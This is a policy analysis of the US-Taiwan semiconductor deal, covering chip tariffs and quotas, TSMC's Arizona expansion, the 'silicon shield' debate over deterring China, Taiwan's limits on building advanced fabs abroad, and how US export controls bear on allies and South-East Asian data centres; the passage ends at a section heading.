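### Does the $250 billion include earlier promises?

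TSMC had pledged $165 billion for Arizona before the deal, and accounts differ on whether any of that counts towards the $250 billion target. The Commerce Department called the $250 billion "new" investment, which suggests that it doesn't. In July 2026 TSMC pledged another $100 billion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited the January deal for this pledge but did not explain how much of TSMC's total counted towards the target.

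The answer makes a large difference to what other Taiwanese companies still have to invest.

| TSMC pledges that count | Amount from TSMC | Left for other companies |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 only | $100 billion | $150 billion |
| March 2025 and July 2026 | $200 billion | $50 billion |
| All since 2020 | $265 billion | Nothing |

The word "new" fits the first row best. But without a published list of qualifying projects, outsiders can't tell which reading is correct, and either government could later choose the one that suits it.

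### How the chip quota would work

The most valuable part of the deal for the chip industry may be a tariff-free quota. If the United States put a broad Section 232 tariff on chips, a Taiwanese company that builds chipmaking capacity in the United States could import a certain quantity of chips without paying it.

Suppose a company is building an American fab that will process 100,000 wafers a year.

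duty-free imports during construction = 2.5 × 100,000 = 250,000 wafers

duty-free imports once the fab is complete = 1.5 × 100,000 = 150,000 wafers

During construction the company would pay a reduced rate, which the Commerce Department has not specified, on anything above the quota.

When the new fab opens, the quota falls by the amount the fab can make, so the company can still supply American customers with 250,000 wafers' worth of chips duty-free. Of those wafers, 100,000, or 40 percent, then come from the American fab. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wants to move the same share of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, though the match may be a coincidence.

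Because the larger quota depends on planned capacity, a company could gain by announcing a big fab and building it slowly. The deal limits this by applying the larger quota only during an "approved construction period". How well the limit works depends largely on how strictly American officials set and enforce the deadline.

The quota looks generous for TSMC. Once the company has built all its announced fabs, about 30 percent of its capacity at 2 nm and below will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. TSMC would then make about 70 of these wafers in Taiwan for every 30 in Arizona. If officials based the quota on those processes alone, TSMC could import 75 wafers under it during construction, more than the 70 it would make in Taiwan, and 45 afterwards. TSMC might never reach the limit, since many of its chips go into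 products that other countries buy. A smaller Taiwanese chipmaker with no American project would have no quota.

Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said in June that she wanted the details of the quota and a list of exemptions settled before any wider tariff took effect. Until then, she said, the later the tariff came, the better. Many Taiwanese chips enter the United States inside servers that companies such as Foxconn assemble, and it is unclear whether a server maker could use a quota that TSMC had earned.

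### The tariffs have changed since January

Taiwan had promised investment partly in return for a lower reciprocal tariff, but that tariff soon disappeared. Trump had imposed it under an emergency-powers law, saying that trade deficits had caused an emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorise tariffs.

The administration then turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign trade practices after an investigation. In July it announced a 10 percent duty on certain Taiwanese goods. Cheng said the rate was not final, because it depended on a separate US investigation into whether Taiwan's manufacturers had too much capacity (Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026)).

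In November the US trade representative proposed a duty of up to 15 percent, with exemptions for chips, computers and servers. The exemptions also cover chipmaking equipment, according to *美301調查豁免清單 台股14廠快筆記* from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. The proposal would restore the ceiling in the January deal, but the trade representative has also kept open the option of a duty of up to 25 percent, which would exceed that ceiling. A hearing is due in January 2027. Taiwan's cabinet said it was confident of preserving the agreement.

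Chips face separate duties under Section 232, so Taiwanese exporters now have to follow several tariffs at once.

| Tariff | Rate | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 20%, cut to 15% in the January deal | Lost its legal basis in February |
| Section 301, July 2026 | 10% on certain goods | Due to take effect on 24 July |
| Section 301, November 2026 | Up to 15%, or up to 25% under the alternative | Proposed, with chips, computers and servers exempt under the 15% plan |
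| Section 232 on some advanced chips | 25% | In force since January, with American data centres exempt |
| Wider Section 232 on chips | Not set | Threatened |

The existing 25 percent chip duty, which also applies to H200s bound for China, has seven exemptions based on how the buyer will use the chips. The most important is for American data centres. The Commerce Department owed the president a report by 1 July that could decide whether that exemption survives, but had not published it by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The president has also reserved the power to tax a much wider range of chips, chipmaking machines and products that contain chips, which could include whole servers.

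The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby, estimated that ending the data-centre exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. It also predicted that companies would cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association has an interest in a high estimate, but at early 2026 import levels, the duty on computer processing units alone would be about $72 billion a year, so an estimate in the tens of billions is reasonable.

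At a ceremony in Phoenix on 4 December, Trump made a much larger threat, saying that companies had two years before tariffs would reach 200 percent and that goods made in the United States would be exempt (EconoTimes' *Trump Says TSMC’s Planned Arizona Investment Will Reach $365 Billion* (2026)). At that rate, the duty on a $30,000 accelerator would be $60,000. But the remark doesn't itself create a tariff, and the cost of one would fall heavily on the American companies whose data centres the administration has so far protected.

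The January deal has given Taiwan less certainty than its government wanted. Taiwan's chips and servers have mostly escaped new duties, but chiefly because American buyers need these products, and Washington can still withdraw the exemptions. The deal's clearest benefit would be the quota, but it won't be worth much unless Washington imposes the wider chip tariff.

### From $12 billion to $265 billion

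TSMC has raised its commitment to Arizona four times since announcing the project in 2020.

| Announced | Total | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $12 billion | One fab |
| December 2022 | $40 billion | Two fabs |
| 2024 | $65 billion | Three fabs |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | Four more plants, for 12 fabs and packaging plants in all |

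TSMC's total of $265 billion is the one to use, since TSMC would have to spend the money. Many reports gave a higher total after the December ceremony, where TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, spoke of investing an additional $100 billion. Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei had meant the $100 billion from July and that the total was still $265 billion, but the White House repeated Trump's figure (Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026)).

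Lutnick had used the lower figure himself in his speech at the ceremony. Trump leaned over to correct him, and Lutnick apologised to the audience and switched to $365 billion, according to *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億* (黃, 2026).

The $265 billion combines money that TSMC has already spent with money for plants it has not started. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC spent about $14 billion on plant and equipment worldwide. At that rate, $265 billion would be almost five years of its total spending. If 30 percent of its spending went to Arizona, the whole programme would take about 16 years, though TSMC could shorten that by increasing its budget.

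American taxpayers are paying a small part of the cost. TSMC can receive up to $6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip production in the United States. That was about 10 percent of TSMC's earlier $65 billion plan and is 2.5 percent of the current one. Trump has called the law "a horrible, horrible thing", but his administration has continued the Arizona project that the law helped to fund.

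It is hard to tell how much of the increase came from American pressure. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the rise to $165 billion largely to the threat of tariffs. The Commerce Department credited the January deal with the next $100 billion, while Wei, in the same press release, said the money was meant to meet strong demand from American customers. Demand for AI chips grew greatly over the same period, and TSMC would have needed new fabs somewhere. Tariffs and subsidies probably influenced where it planned to build them more than how many it planned.

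### What stands in Phoenix

Only the first fab is producing chips in volume. TSMC has nearly finished preparing the second and is at earlier stages with the others.

| Plant | Process | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4 nm | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3 nm | Building complete; machines due to start arriving in late 2026 and production in 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2 nm or newer | Construction began in April 2025; machines due in September 2027 |
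| Fab 4 | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |
| Fab 5 | 1.4 nm, according to Trump | Construction began on 4 December 2026 |
| Fab 6 | Not specified | Planned |
| Two packaging plants | – | Due to open by 2028 |
| Further plants from the July 2026 pledge | 2 nm or newer | Planned |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the dates for the machines and reports that the first fab was contributing to TSMC's profits. On its website, TSMC lists the six fabs, two packaging plants and research centre as "current plans underway", but describes the later plants as an "intent" to build. TSMC could still change the later plans if demand for AI chips weakened.

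In January 2026, however, TSMC paid $197 million for land that could hold at least five more fabs, according to Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026). The company now has about 2,000 acres in two neighbouring campuses and plans to bring its 1.4 nm process, A14, to Phoenix (Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026)).

The first fab already makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. The share of its chips that work is comparable to that at TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix. Apple is the site's first and largest customer, and AMD also has chips made there. TSMC expects the campus to produce tens of thousands of wafers a month, but has not published each fab's output.

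Wafers made in Phoenix still need advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of that in Taiwan. Until its American packaging plants open, Blackwell processors made in Arizona will generally have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan in 2027, the United States would have a supply of advanced processors but would struggle to turn them into AI accelerators.

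The new campus will also create few permanent jobs for its cost. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona and expects to employ over 18,000 once the campus is finished. The White House gives a lower estimate of more than 10,000 direct jobs for the expansion. Even by TSMC's figure, the investment comes to almost $15 million per job. Most of the money spent on a fab buys machines, so the project makes much more sense as a way to secure chips than to create jobs.

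### Slow and expensive to build

TSMC took nearly five years to get its first Arizona fab from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two years for a typical fab in Taiwan (TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*). Labour problems and rising costs slowed the work. The fab's good yields suggest that the main problem was building and staffing it, and that TSMC could then run its processes as well as it does in Taiwan.

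The second fab has been slow too. TSMC (2022) said in December of that year that construction had begun and production would start in 2026, a year earlier than it now expects. The date for installing machines is almost four years after that announcement. For the third fab, TSMC plans to take about 29 months from groundbreaking to installing machines. If it keeps to that schedule, it will have learned to build considerably faster in Arizona.

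At the same pace, machines would start arriving at the fifth fab around May 2029, and production would begin some months later. That is after Trump's two-year deadline for 200 percent tariffs. Even a fab built as quickly as in Taiwan would open just before the deadline. TSMC would therefore need the quota or another exemption to avoid the duty in the meantime.

The announced totals suggest a cost of about $20 billion per fab in the 2022 plan and about $25 billion for each additional plant in the July 2026 pledge. Part of the increase reflects newer processes, which need more expensive machines wherever the plants are built. TSMC is profitable enough to absorb extra costs in Arizona, but a smaller chipmaker or supplier might not be.

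Workers will be harder to supply than money. TSMC runs free training for technicians without college degrees, and Arizona has set up its own programmes. Technicians can learn parts of the job in months, but engineers who can improve a new process need years of experience in a fab. TSMC will have to send some of these engineers from Taiwan, where it is also opening new plants. Water is also a concern in a desert city, and TSMC plans to complete a recycling plant in 2028 that would let it reuse at least 90 percent of its water.

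### Can 40 percent of the supply chain move?

Lutnick has said the administration wants to bring 40 percent of Taiwan's semiconductor supply chain to the United States and make America "self-sufficient". The Commerce Department says America's share of world wafer production fell from 37 percent in 1990 to less than 10 percent in 2024. Officials worry that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips the American military would need to fight it.

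Taiwan's government accepts more investment in America but rejects the target. Cheng has called the target unrealistic and said the most advanced research and manufacturing must happen first in Taiwan. Wu Cheng-wen, who heads the National Science and Technology Council, has said Taiwan will not let its chip industry be "hollowed out". Both objections stem from a fear of losing American protection.

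Cheng is probably right about the target, at least for the next several years. TSMC's plans would put about 30 percent of its 2 nm and newer capacity in Arizona once it has built every fab it has announced. The American share of its total capacity would be lower, because TSMC runs its older processes mostly in Taiwan. It also plans to build more new plants in Taiwan than abroad over the next few years. To reach a 40 percent American share, TSMC would need two wafers of capacity in the United States for every three in Taiwan, where its capacity keeps growing.

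The rest of the supply chain is behind TSMC in moving to Arizona. The state has attracted more than 70 semiconductor projects since 2020, worth over $314 billion, according to the City of Phoenix. If that includes TSMC's full $265 billion, all the other companies together account for only about $50 billion. Many of Taiwan's packaging companies, materials suppliers and repair workshops are small businesses that benefit from being close to many fabs. They have little reason to open a second plant in Arizona for one customer until that customer buys enough there to keep it busy.

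Lutnick has not explained how he would measure the 40 percent, and a narrower target would be easier to reach. TSMC could probably make enough advanced chips in Arizona for the American military within a few years, since weapons need far fewer chips than data centres do. Supplying the AI industry from American plants would take much longer, and the shortfall will be largest while the chips are still packaged in Taiwan.

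## Do chip factories protect Taiwan from attack?

Taiwan is reluctant to move its chip industry abroad partly because of the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips deters China from attacking or gives the United States a reason to defend the island. The chips do make a war more damaging for both China and the United States. But China wanted Taiwan, and the United States protected it, long before either needed its chips.

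### Addison's argument

Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong, set out the idea that chip factories protect Taiwan from attack in his 2001 book *Silicon Shield*. He had already made the case in a newspaper article, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (Addison, 2000), when Taiwan was the world's third-largest producer of computer hardware. He warned that an attack would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of American, Japanese and European technology companies.

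Addison believed that China's leaders understood this damage and would hesitate to cause it. He also argued that American dependence on Taiwanese factories made it "highly probable" that the United States would fight for the island, although Washington had never promised to. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with protecting Kuwait from a dictator.

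The 2000 article said little about China's own need for Taiwanese chips, which later became central to the argument. By 2009 the Taipei Times was summarising Addison as arguing that an attack would be self-destructive. It quoted Andy Grove of Intel, who called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction".

### Would Beijing's decision turn on chips?

An invasion of Taiwan would hurt China. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that it would leave the company's factories "non-operable" and cause economic turmoil on both sides, the Taipei Times reported.

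Beijing has also been careful not to harm TSMC. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China stopped exporting natural sand to the island, supposedly to hurt its chipmakers. But chipmakers don't use natural sand, according to GZERO Media's *Will a silicon shield help protect Taiwan?*. They use wafers made from high-purity quartz, which comes mainly from the United States. China therefore chose a minor punishment that didn't threaten its own chip supply, but a decision about war would involve much more than trade.

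The Council on Foreign Relations' *Will China’s Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* argues that chips discourage China from attacking Taiwan but are unlikely to prevent an attack. China wanted Taiwan before the chip industry existed. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack and accept the economic damage.

Still, Chinese leaders have put off taking Taiwan before because of the problems it would bring. In 1975 Mao Zedong told US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that he would not want Taiwan back then because it was full of counter-revolutionaries, and suggested waiting a hundred years. Chip factories probably do the most to deter an attack when Beijing sees no urgent reason to act, and would do much less if it thought it was about to lose Taiwan for good.

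### What a war would cost

CFR expects a blockade or invasion to halt supply chains around the world, cut output by trillions of dollars and cause a global depression. It assumes that replacing Taiwan's lost capacity would take years.

Two companies' sales show how the losses could reach that size. TSMC's revenue is now about $47 billion a quarter, and Nvidia's is about $116 billion. If a blockade stopped all of TSMC's production for three months, TSMC would lose about $47 billion in sales, and probably more, because new wafers take months to finish once a fab restarts. If an invasion put the plants out of use for three years and nobody replaced them, Nvidia alone could lose up to $1.4 trillion in sales at its current rate.

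That is an upper limit for Nvidia, because the company has other suppliers for some chips and could raise prices. But it leaves out Apple, carmakers, shipping, sanctions and the fighting itself. China would also lose more than chip sales, since a war would threaten most of its trade with the United States and its allies.

### Could China run the captured plants?

TSMC constantly adjusts its processes with engineers from its foreign suppliers. According to EU Cyber Direct, they kept working together through augmented reality when the pandemic closed borders. EU Cyber Direct considers TSMC unlikely to survive an invasion as a working business, even if the buildings were hardly damaged and the engineers stayed.

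This is a good reason to doubt that China would invade to seize the fabs. *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) also calls the chip industry a weak incentive for an invasion. Its publisher, Defense Priorities, is a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy.

A takeover without much fighting would be harder for the United States to respond to. In one scenario from Baker Institute (2024) research, Beijing gains control of TSMC by coercion. The United States could then cut off parts and servicing, but that would also cut off its own main source of AI chips. If it kept supplying TSMC to avoid a shortage, China would have working fabs and powerful leverage over American companies.

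### A threat to destroy the fabs

Some American strategists want to make sure China could not benefit from TSMC. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the company's plants if China invaded. They doubted that the United States could rely on its military to stop an attack. A Chinese analyst had told them that China's forces aimed to take the island in 14 hours, while American and Japanese forces would need 24 to respond.

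Under the plan, an automatic mechanism might destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed, and the United States would help Taiwanese engineers escape. Taiwan would also prepare missile strikes on Chinese fabs, including SMIC's in Shanghai, while the United States organised a ban on chip exports to China. In return for Chinese restraint, Washington would state clearly that it had no plans to support formal Taiwanese independence. McKinney and Harris cited Sweden's threat to destroy its own iron ore mines if Nazi Germany invaded.

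They admitted that none of these penalties alone would deter China and that it would be hard to make Beijing believe the threat. Taiwan's leaders would have to convince China that they would ruin Taiwan's economy in a war they expected to lose.

The plan drew several objections:

- CFR's *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that China would invade for political reasons, so wrecked fabs would not put it off. The United States could disable the plants anyway by withholding parts and servicing. Chinese state media had also used talk of such plans to accuse Washington of plotting "the destruction of Taiwan".
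- Taiwan's National Security Bureau agreed that there would be no need to destroy the fabs, because they could not run without foreign equipment and materials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Security Bureau*.
- The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* argues that losing the industry could do more damage to Taiwan than to China.

The critics have the stronger argument about an invasion. If the fabs would stop working anyway, destroying them would do little except make the loss harder to reverse. The threat to destroy them would be most useful against a coerced takeover, in which China might acquire working plants, but a takeover without an invasion would not trigger a mechanism that depends on one.

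### Have export controls given China less to lose?

A country that can't buy Taiwan's best chips has less reason to protect the factories that make them. Soon after the first American controls, Jason Hsu (2022), a former Taiwanese legislator, warned that cutting China off completely from advanced chips could leave it with "nothing to lose by invading".

China would still lose advanced chips if it attacked Taiwan, because its companies use Nvidia chips made there, including those they rent abroad. Each new restriction, such as the American rules of November 2026, reduces that loss, but not the trade, money and lives China would lose.

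*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) described a greater danger, that China could slow American AI companies by stopping chip production in Taiwan. China might be tempted to do this if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI. The temptation would be greatest before American fabs could replace Taiwan's, which Powers-Riggs and Bresnick did not expect before 2030.

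American leaders have encouraged that belief. At the December 2026 ceremony for TSMC's fifth Phoenix fab, Trump said that whoever won the race for superintelligence would be the winner, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also gave reasons for doubt. They expect politics to remain the main influence on China's decision. China's economy is fragile, corruption scandals have raised questions about its army, and its leaders may not believe that human-level AI is close.

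An attack would also be a poor way for China to catch up in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 China had about 2 million H100-equivalents and the United States had about 14 million. Huawei can make about 1 million a year. At that rate, it would need about 12 years to close the gap, even if the United States received no new chips and kept its existing ones running. Faster Chinese production would shorten this, but the gap has widened since 2025.

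Beijing's recent behaviour also suggests that it does not think a few months' lead in AI is worth a war. In November 2026 it was leaving hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong to protect its own chipmakers. If it valued that lead enough to fight for it, it would probably have let those chips in.

### Would the United States fight for chips?

The United States has a strong economic reason to prevent a war over Taiwan. Once fighting starts, chips become a weaker reason to join, because the war would probably halt production at the fabs. Addison's comparison with Kuwait fails because a country can repair its oil wells after a war and pump from the same field, whereas a fab that had lost its staff and suppliers might take years to recover. Defense Priorities concludes that neither a blockade nor a long invasion would justify risking a war with China for the sake of chips.

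The United States has reasons to defend Taiwan besides its chips. President Truman sent the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, decades before TSMC existed. In 1996, President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups after China fired missiles near the island, though Addison thought he did so partly to protect Taiwan's exports. McKinney and Harris point out that Taiwan's fall would end a successful democracy and strengthen China's position in East Asia.

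### Taiwan's limit on plants abroad

Taiwan's government tries to preserve the island's importance by keeping the newest technology at home. Officials call the current policy "N-2", meaning that plants abroad should use processes at least two generations behind Taiwan's.

The policy has changed several times. The Taipei Times put the earlier limit at two generations, while Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwanese government lifts foreign chip making restrictions* put it at one. The government dropped that limit around the time TSMC began production in Arizona. In 2025, Taiwan revised its Industrial Innovation Act to require government approval for large investments abroad. The act is worded generally, but the premier confirmed that it was essentially about TSMC and that the government wanted a one-generation gap, according to heise's *Now official*. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan considers TSMC export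 ban* later reported that officials were considering a two-generation gap.

The two-generation limit is still not written into law. Wu Cheng-wen, the science minister in the Democratic Progressive Party-led government, confirmed this in parliament on 8 December 2026, and the premier, Cho Jung-tai, called it a tacit understanding between government and industry (蕃新聞's *N-2原則未明文化 吳誠文：明年下半年進1.4奈米* (2026)). Liu Shu-pin, a legislator from the opposition Taiwan People's Party, wanted a legal basis for the limit and a way to enforce it. She argued that without penalties, companies could leave if Taiwan became unstable.

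Wu insisted that TSMC was following the policy. He said that by the time the company made 3 nm chips in Arizona, Taiwan would have reached 1.4 nm. He defined a new generation as roughly 0.7 times the size of the last, so 3 nm is two generations behind 1.4 nm.

Wu's timing is optimistic, since his claim holds only if trial production counts. TSMC plans to start 3 nm production in Phoenix in the second half of 2027 (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*). Its first 1.4 nm fab in Taiwan should begin trial production after April 2027, but the official date for volume production is 2028 (권, 2026, *대만 TSMC, 내년 4월 '1.4나노 반도체' 시험생산...6개월 단축*).

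The table compares volume production in both places. TSMC has not announced production dates for the third and fifth fabs, so their dates are estimates based on production starting about a year after the machines arrive.

| Phoenix fab | Process there | Volume production | Taiwan's newest process then | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4 nm | Late 2024 | 3 nm | 1 |
| Fab 2 | 3 nm | Second half of 2027 | 2 nm | 1 |
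| Fab 3 | 2 nm | About late 2028 | 1.4 nm | 1 |
| Fab 5 | 1.4 nm | About 2030 | 1.4 nm | 0 |

TSMC also plans a 1.6 nm process. If officials count that as a generation, the second and third fabs would be two generations behind Taiwan, but the fifth would still be level.

The 1.4 nm plant is therefore very hard to reconcile with a two-generation limit. Taiwan would first have to reach about 0.7 nm (1.4 × 0.7 × 0.7). At TSMC's recent pace of about three years per generation, that would happen around 2034. Either the government will have to accept a smaller gap, or TSMC will have to delay the plant or use an older process there.

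The cabinet made a looser promise in July 2026, when TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans. The cabinet said it would work to keep the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). The Central News Agency reported that it also promised to keep the largest production capacity and the most complete network of suppliers there. The Phoenix plant is compatible with this promise if TSMC introduces each process in Taiwan first and produces more with it there. Trump said the plant would make the world's first 1.4 nm chips, but TSMC plans to start making them in Taiwan a year or more earlier.

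### Does Arizona make Taiwan less safe?

Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called the American plants "an extension and expansion" of Taiwan's technology industry, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Denies US Deal Harms Economy as TSMC Builds Abroad* (2026). Raymond Greene, who heads the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), described TSMC's July pledge as a sign of confidence in US-Taiwan relations, according to Focus Taiwan's *AIT welcomes TSMC's additional US$100 billion U.S. investment pledge* (2026).

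Officials also point to the larger scale of chipmaking in Taiwan. The economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in early July that TSMC had announced it was building or planning 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and that the United States could never match that number (中央社's *經長：台積電在台灣將建16座廠 美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026)). Two weeks later, TSMC raised its plans for Arizona to 12 plants.

For the next few years, the new plants will do little to reduce American dependence, because TSMC still packages most of its AI chips in Taiwan. By the 2030s, the United States could make enough chips at home to get through a war with less damage. That would weaken the economic case for defending Taiwan, and it is reasonable for Taiwanese people to worry about this.

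But a military supplied with chips from Arizona would find it easier to fight a long war over Taiwan. China would also gain less from an attack meant to slow American AI, because some of the chips would come from fabs it could not easily reach.

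## How have the controls affected America's allies and partners?

A ban on one company's product achieves little if the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. Lam Research of California and Tokyo Electron of Japan both make machines that etch chips. If Washington stopped only Lam from supplying a Chinese fab, Lam would lose the sale and the fab could buy from Tokyo Electron instead. For advanced lithography machines, the United States mainly needs the Netherlands' cooperation, because no American company makes them.

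The foreign direct product rule lets Washington restrict many foreign products without other governments' consent. But allied governments can inspect shipments and question exporters in ways that American officials can't. If Washington imposed its rules against their wishes, allied governments could encourage their companies to stop using American parts.

### Dutch and Japanese limits on chipmaking machines

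In January 2023, three months after the first American rule, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment that July, including machines for cleaning, depositing, etching and lithography. Its rules simplify exports to 42 friendly countries and territories but don't name China. The Dutch rules took effect in September 2023 and covered ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment.

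The Dutch government has extended its export rules. In 2023 Washington claimed control over shipments of two older ASML immersion models to advanced Chinese fabs because the machines contained American parts. A year later the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for the same models, which returned the decision to Dutch officials. In April 2025 the Netherlands added some measuring and inspection equipment to its rules.

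Dutch and Japanese rules are still looser than the American ones. They mostly apply to listed machines, while the American rules also cover ordinary parts for advanced Chinese fabs. Neither country has copied the American ban on citizens helping such fabs, so their engineers can service many machines there that American engineers cannot.

Sales to China rose sharply after the controls began. ASML earned €2.9 billion there in 2022, or 14 percent of its revenue, and €10.2 billion in 2024, or 36 percent. Tokyo Electron made more than 40 percent of its sales in China in the year to March 2025. Some of the increase came from stockpiling, and ASML was also delivering old Chinese orders while other customers delayed theirs. At the start of 2026, ASML expected China's share of its revenue to fall to about 20 percent.

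American toolmakers did well in China too. The House Select Committee on China found that Chinese companies spent $38 billion in 2024 on chipmaking machines from the five largest suppliers, three of them American, up 66 percent from 2022. Allied governments can fairly ask why their companies should give up sales that American competitors still make.

Exemptions from US rules have given allies a reason to write their own. When Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands but not South Korea, Taiwan or Singapore. The MATCH Act, now in the House defence bill, relies more on the threat that Washington will restrict allied toolmakers itself. If the act's 150-day grace period began with the president's signature in late December, it would end in late May 2027. Dutch ministers have defended their restrictions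 at home as the Netherlands' own security decisions, an argument that would be harder to make with an American deadline approaching.

### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea has more to lose inside China because its two big memory makers own fabs there. By most estimates, Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory, which stores files, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM in Wuxi and also has a flash memory plant in Dalian. All three plants need steady supplies of American equipment and parts.

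The October 2022 rule would have cut off much of that supply, but Washington gave the companies a one-year exemption. In 2023 it replaced the exemption with open-ended "validated end-user" status, which let suppliers ship approved equipment to the plants without separate licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security revoked the status in August 2025, effective 31 December. It said it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing plants, but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. It expected the change to add about 1,000 licence applications a year.

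The companies avoided most of that paperwork because in late December 2025 Washington gave each of them a single approval for equipment shipments during 2026. Their plants in China now depend on a new American approval each year, although chipmakers plan investment over many years. If the ban on upgrades continues, these plants will fall behind those in South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix could try to sell the plants in China, but a Chinese buyer would gain working fabs and trained staff.

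The controls also help Samsung and SK Hynix by holding back their Chinese competitors. CXMT would be a more dangerous rival in DRAM if it could buy any chipmaking machine it wanted. The two Korean companies can no longer sell high-bandwidth memory to China, but the worldwide shortage means they have other customers for it.

### South-East Asia's data centres

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand make few of the products that the United States wants to keep from China. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) describes how they have attracted American and Chinese companies by offering land, electricity and a willingness to do business with both sides. The November 2026 rule makes it much harder for them to keep doing business with both, because companies now need a licence to ship advanced chips to these countries, and data centres there need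 one to provide much computing power to Chinese customers.

Days later, on 24 November, the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. By 26 November Dell and Supermicro had told clients in all four countries that Nvidia was blocking shipment of their server orders, according to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026). Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* described the suspension as temporary. If the suspension covered every buyer, Nvidia went further than the rule requires, since the rule allows licensed sales and exempts American-owned customers.

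Nobody publishes how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese companies. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, used known owners and tenants to estimate that 32 percent of live capacity in the four countries has Chinese links. The share is above 45 percent in Malaysia and Thailand. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the four-country figure would be 63 percent. She also cites estimates that China rents 23 percent of its computing power abroad, two-thirds of it in South-East Asia. That would mean about 15 percent of the computing power available to Chinese companies is in South-East Asia.

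Local banks share the risk. Since 2023, data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans, which several banks make together. South-East Asian banks provided 31 percent, or about $15 billion, more than European or Chinese banks did. American private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators and are considering selling them, so the rule could also cost American investors money.

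#### Malaysia

Malaysia has the most at stake. Its government has approved 117 data-centre projects, which would draw up to about 23,500 megawatts in total, or 200 megawatts each on average. The rule's limit on serving Chinese customers is equal to about 758 H100s, which would use roughly 1 megawatt, including cooling and other equipment. An average site could therefore exceed the limit by renting half a percent of its planned capacity to Chinese companies.

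Data centres and cloud computing accounted for 35 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). In *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026), a property consultant in Johor, the main data-centre state, said that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could now struggle to get funding. A former project manager, speaking anonymously, guessed that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might not be built. He explained, plausibly, that some operators had reserved electricity long before they had customers, to lock in the price, and had expected Chinese companies to take half of it.

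Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centre operators to comply with the US chip rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His ministry had them warned not to host or serve the blacklisted companies. But he complained that Malaysia could not enforce the rules without knowing who had bought the chips, and he asked Washington for the importers' names, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Nvidia and American officials may well know more about Malaysia's chip imports than the Malaysian government does.

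Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December that he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. But he refused to let Washington stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His account doesn't match the November rule, which concerns advanced chips entering Malaysia and the data centres that use them. He may have been describing a separate demand in trade talks.

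#### Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand

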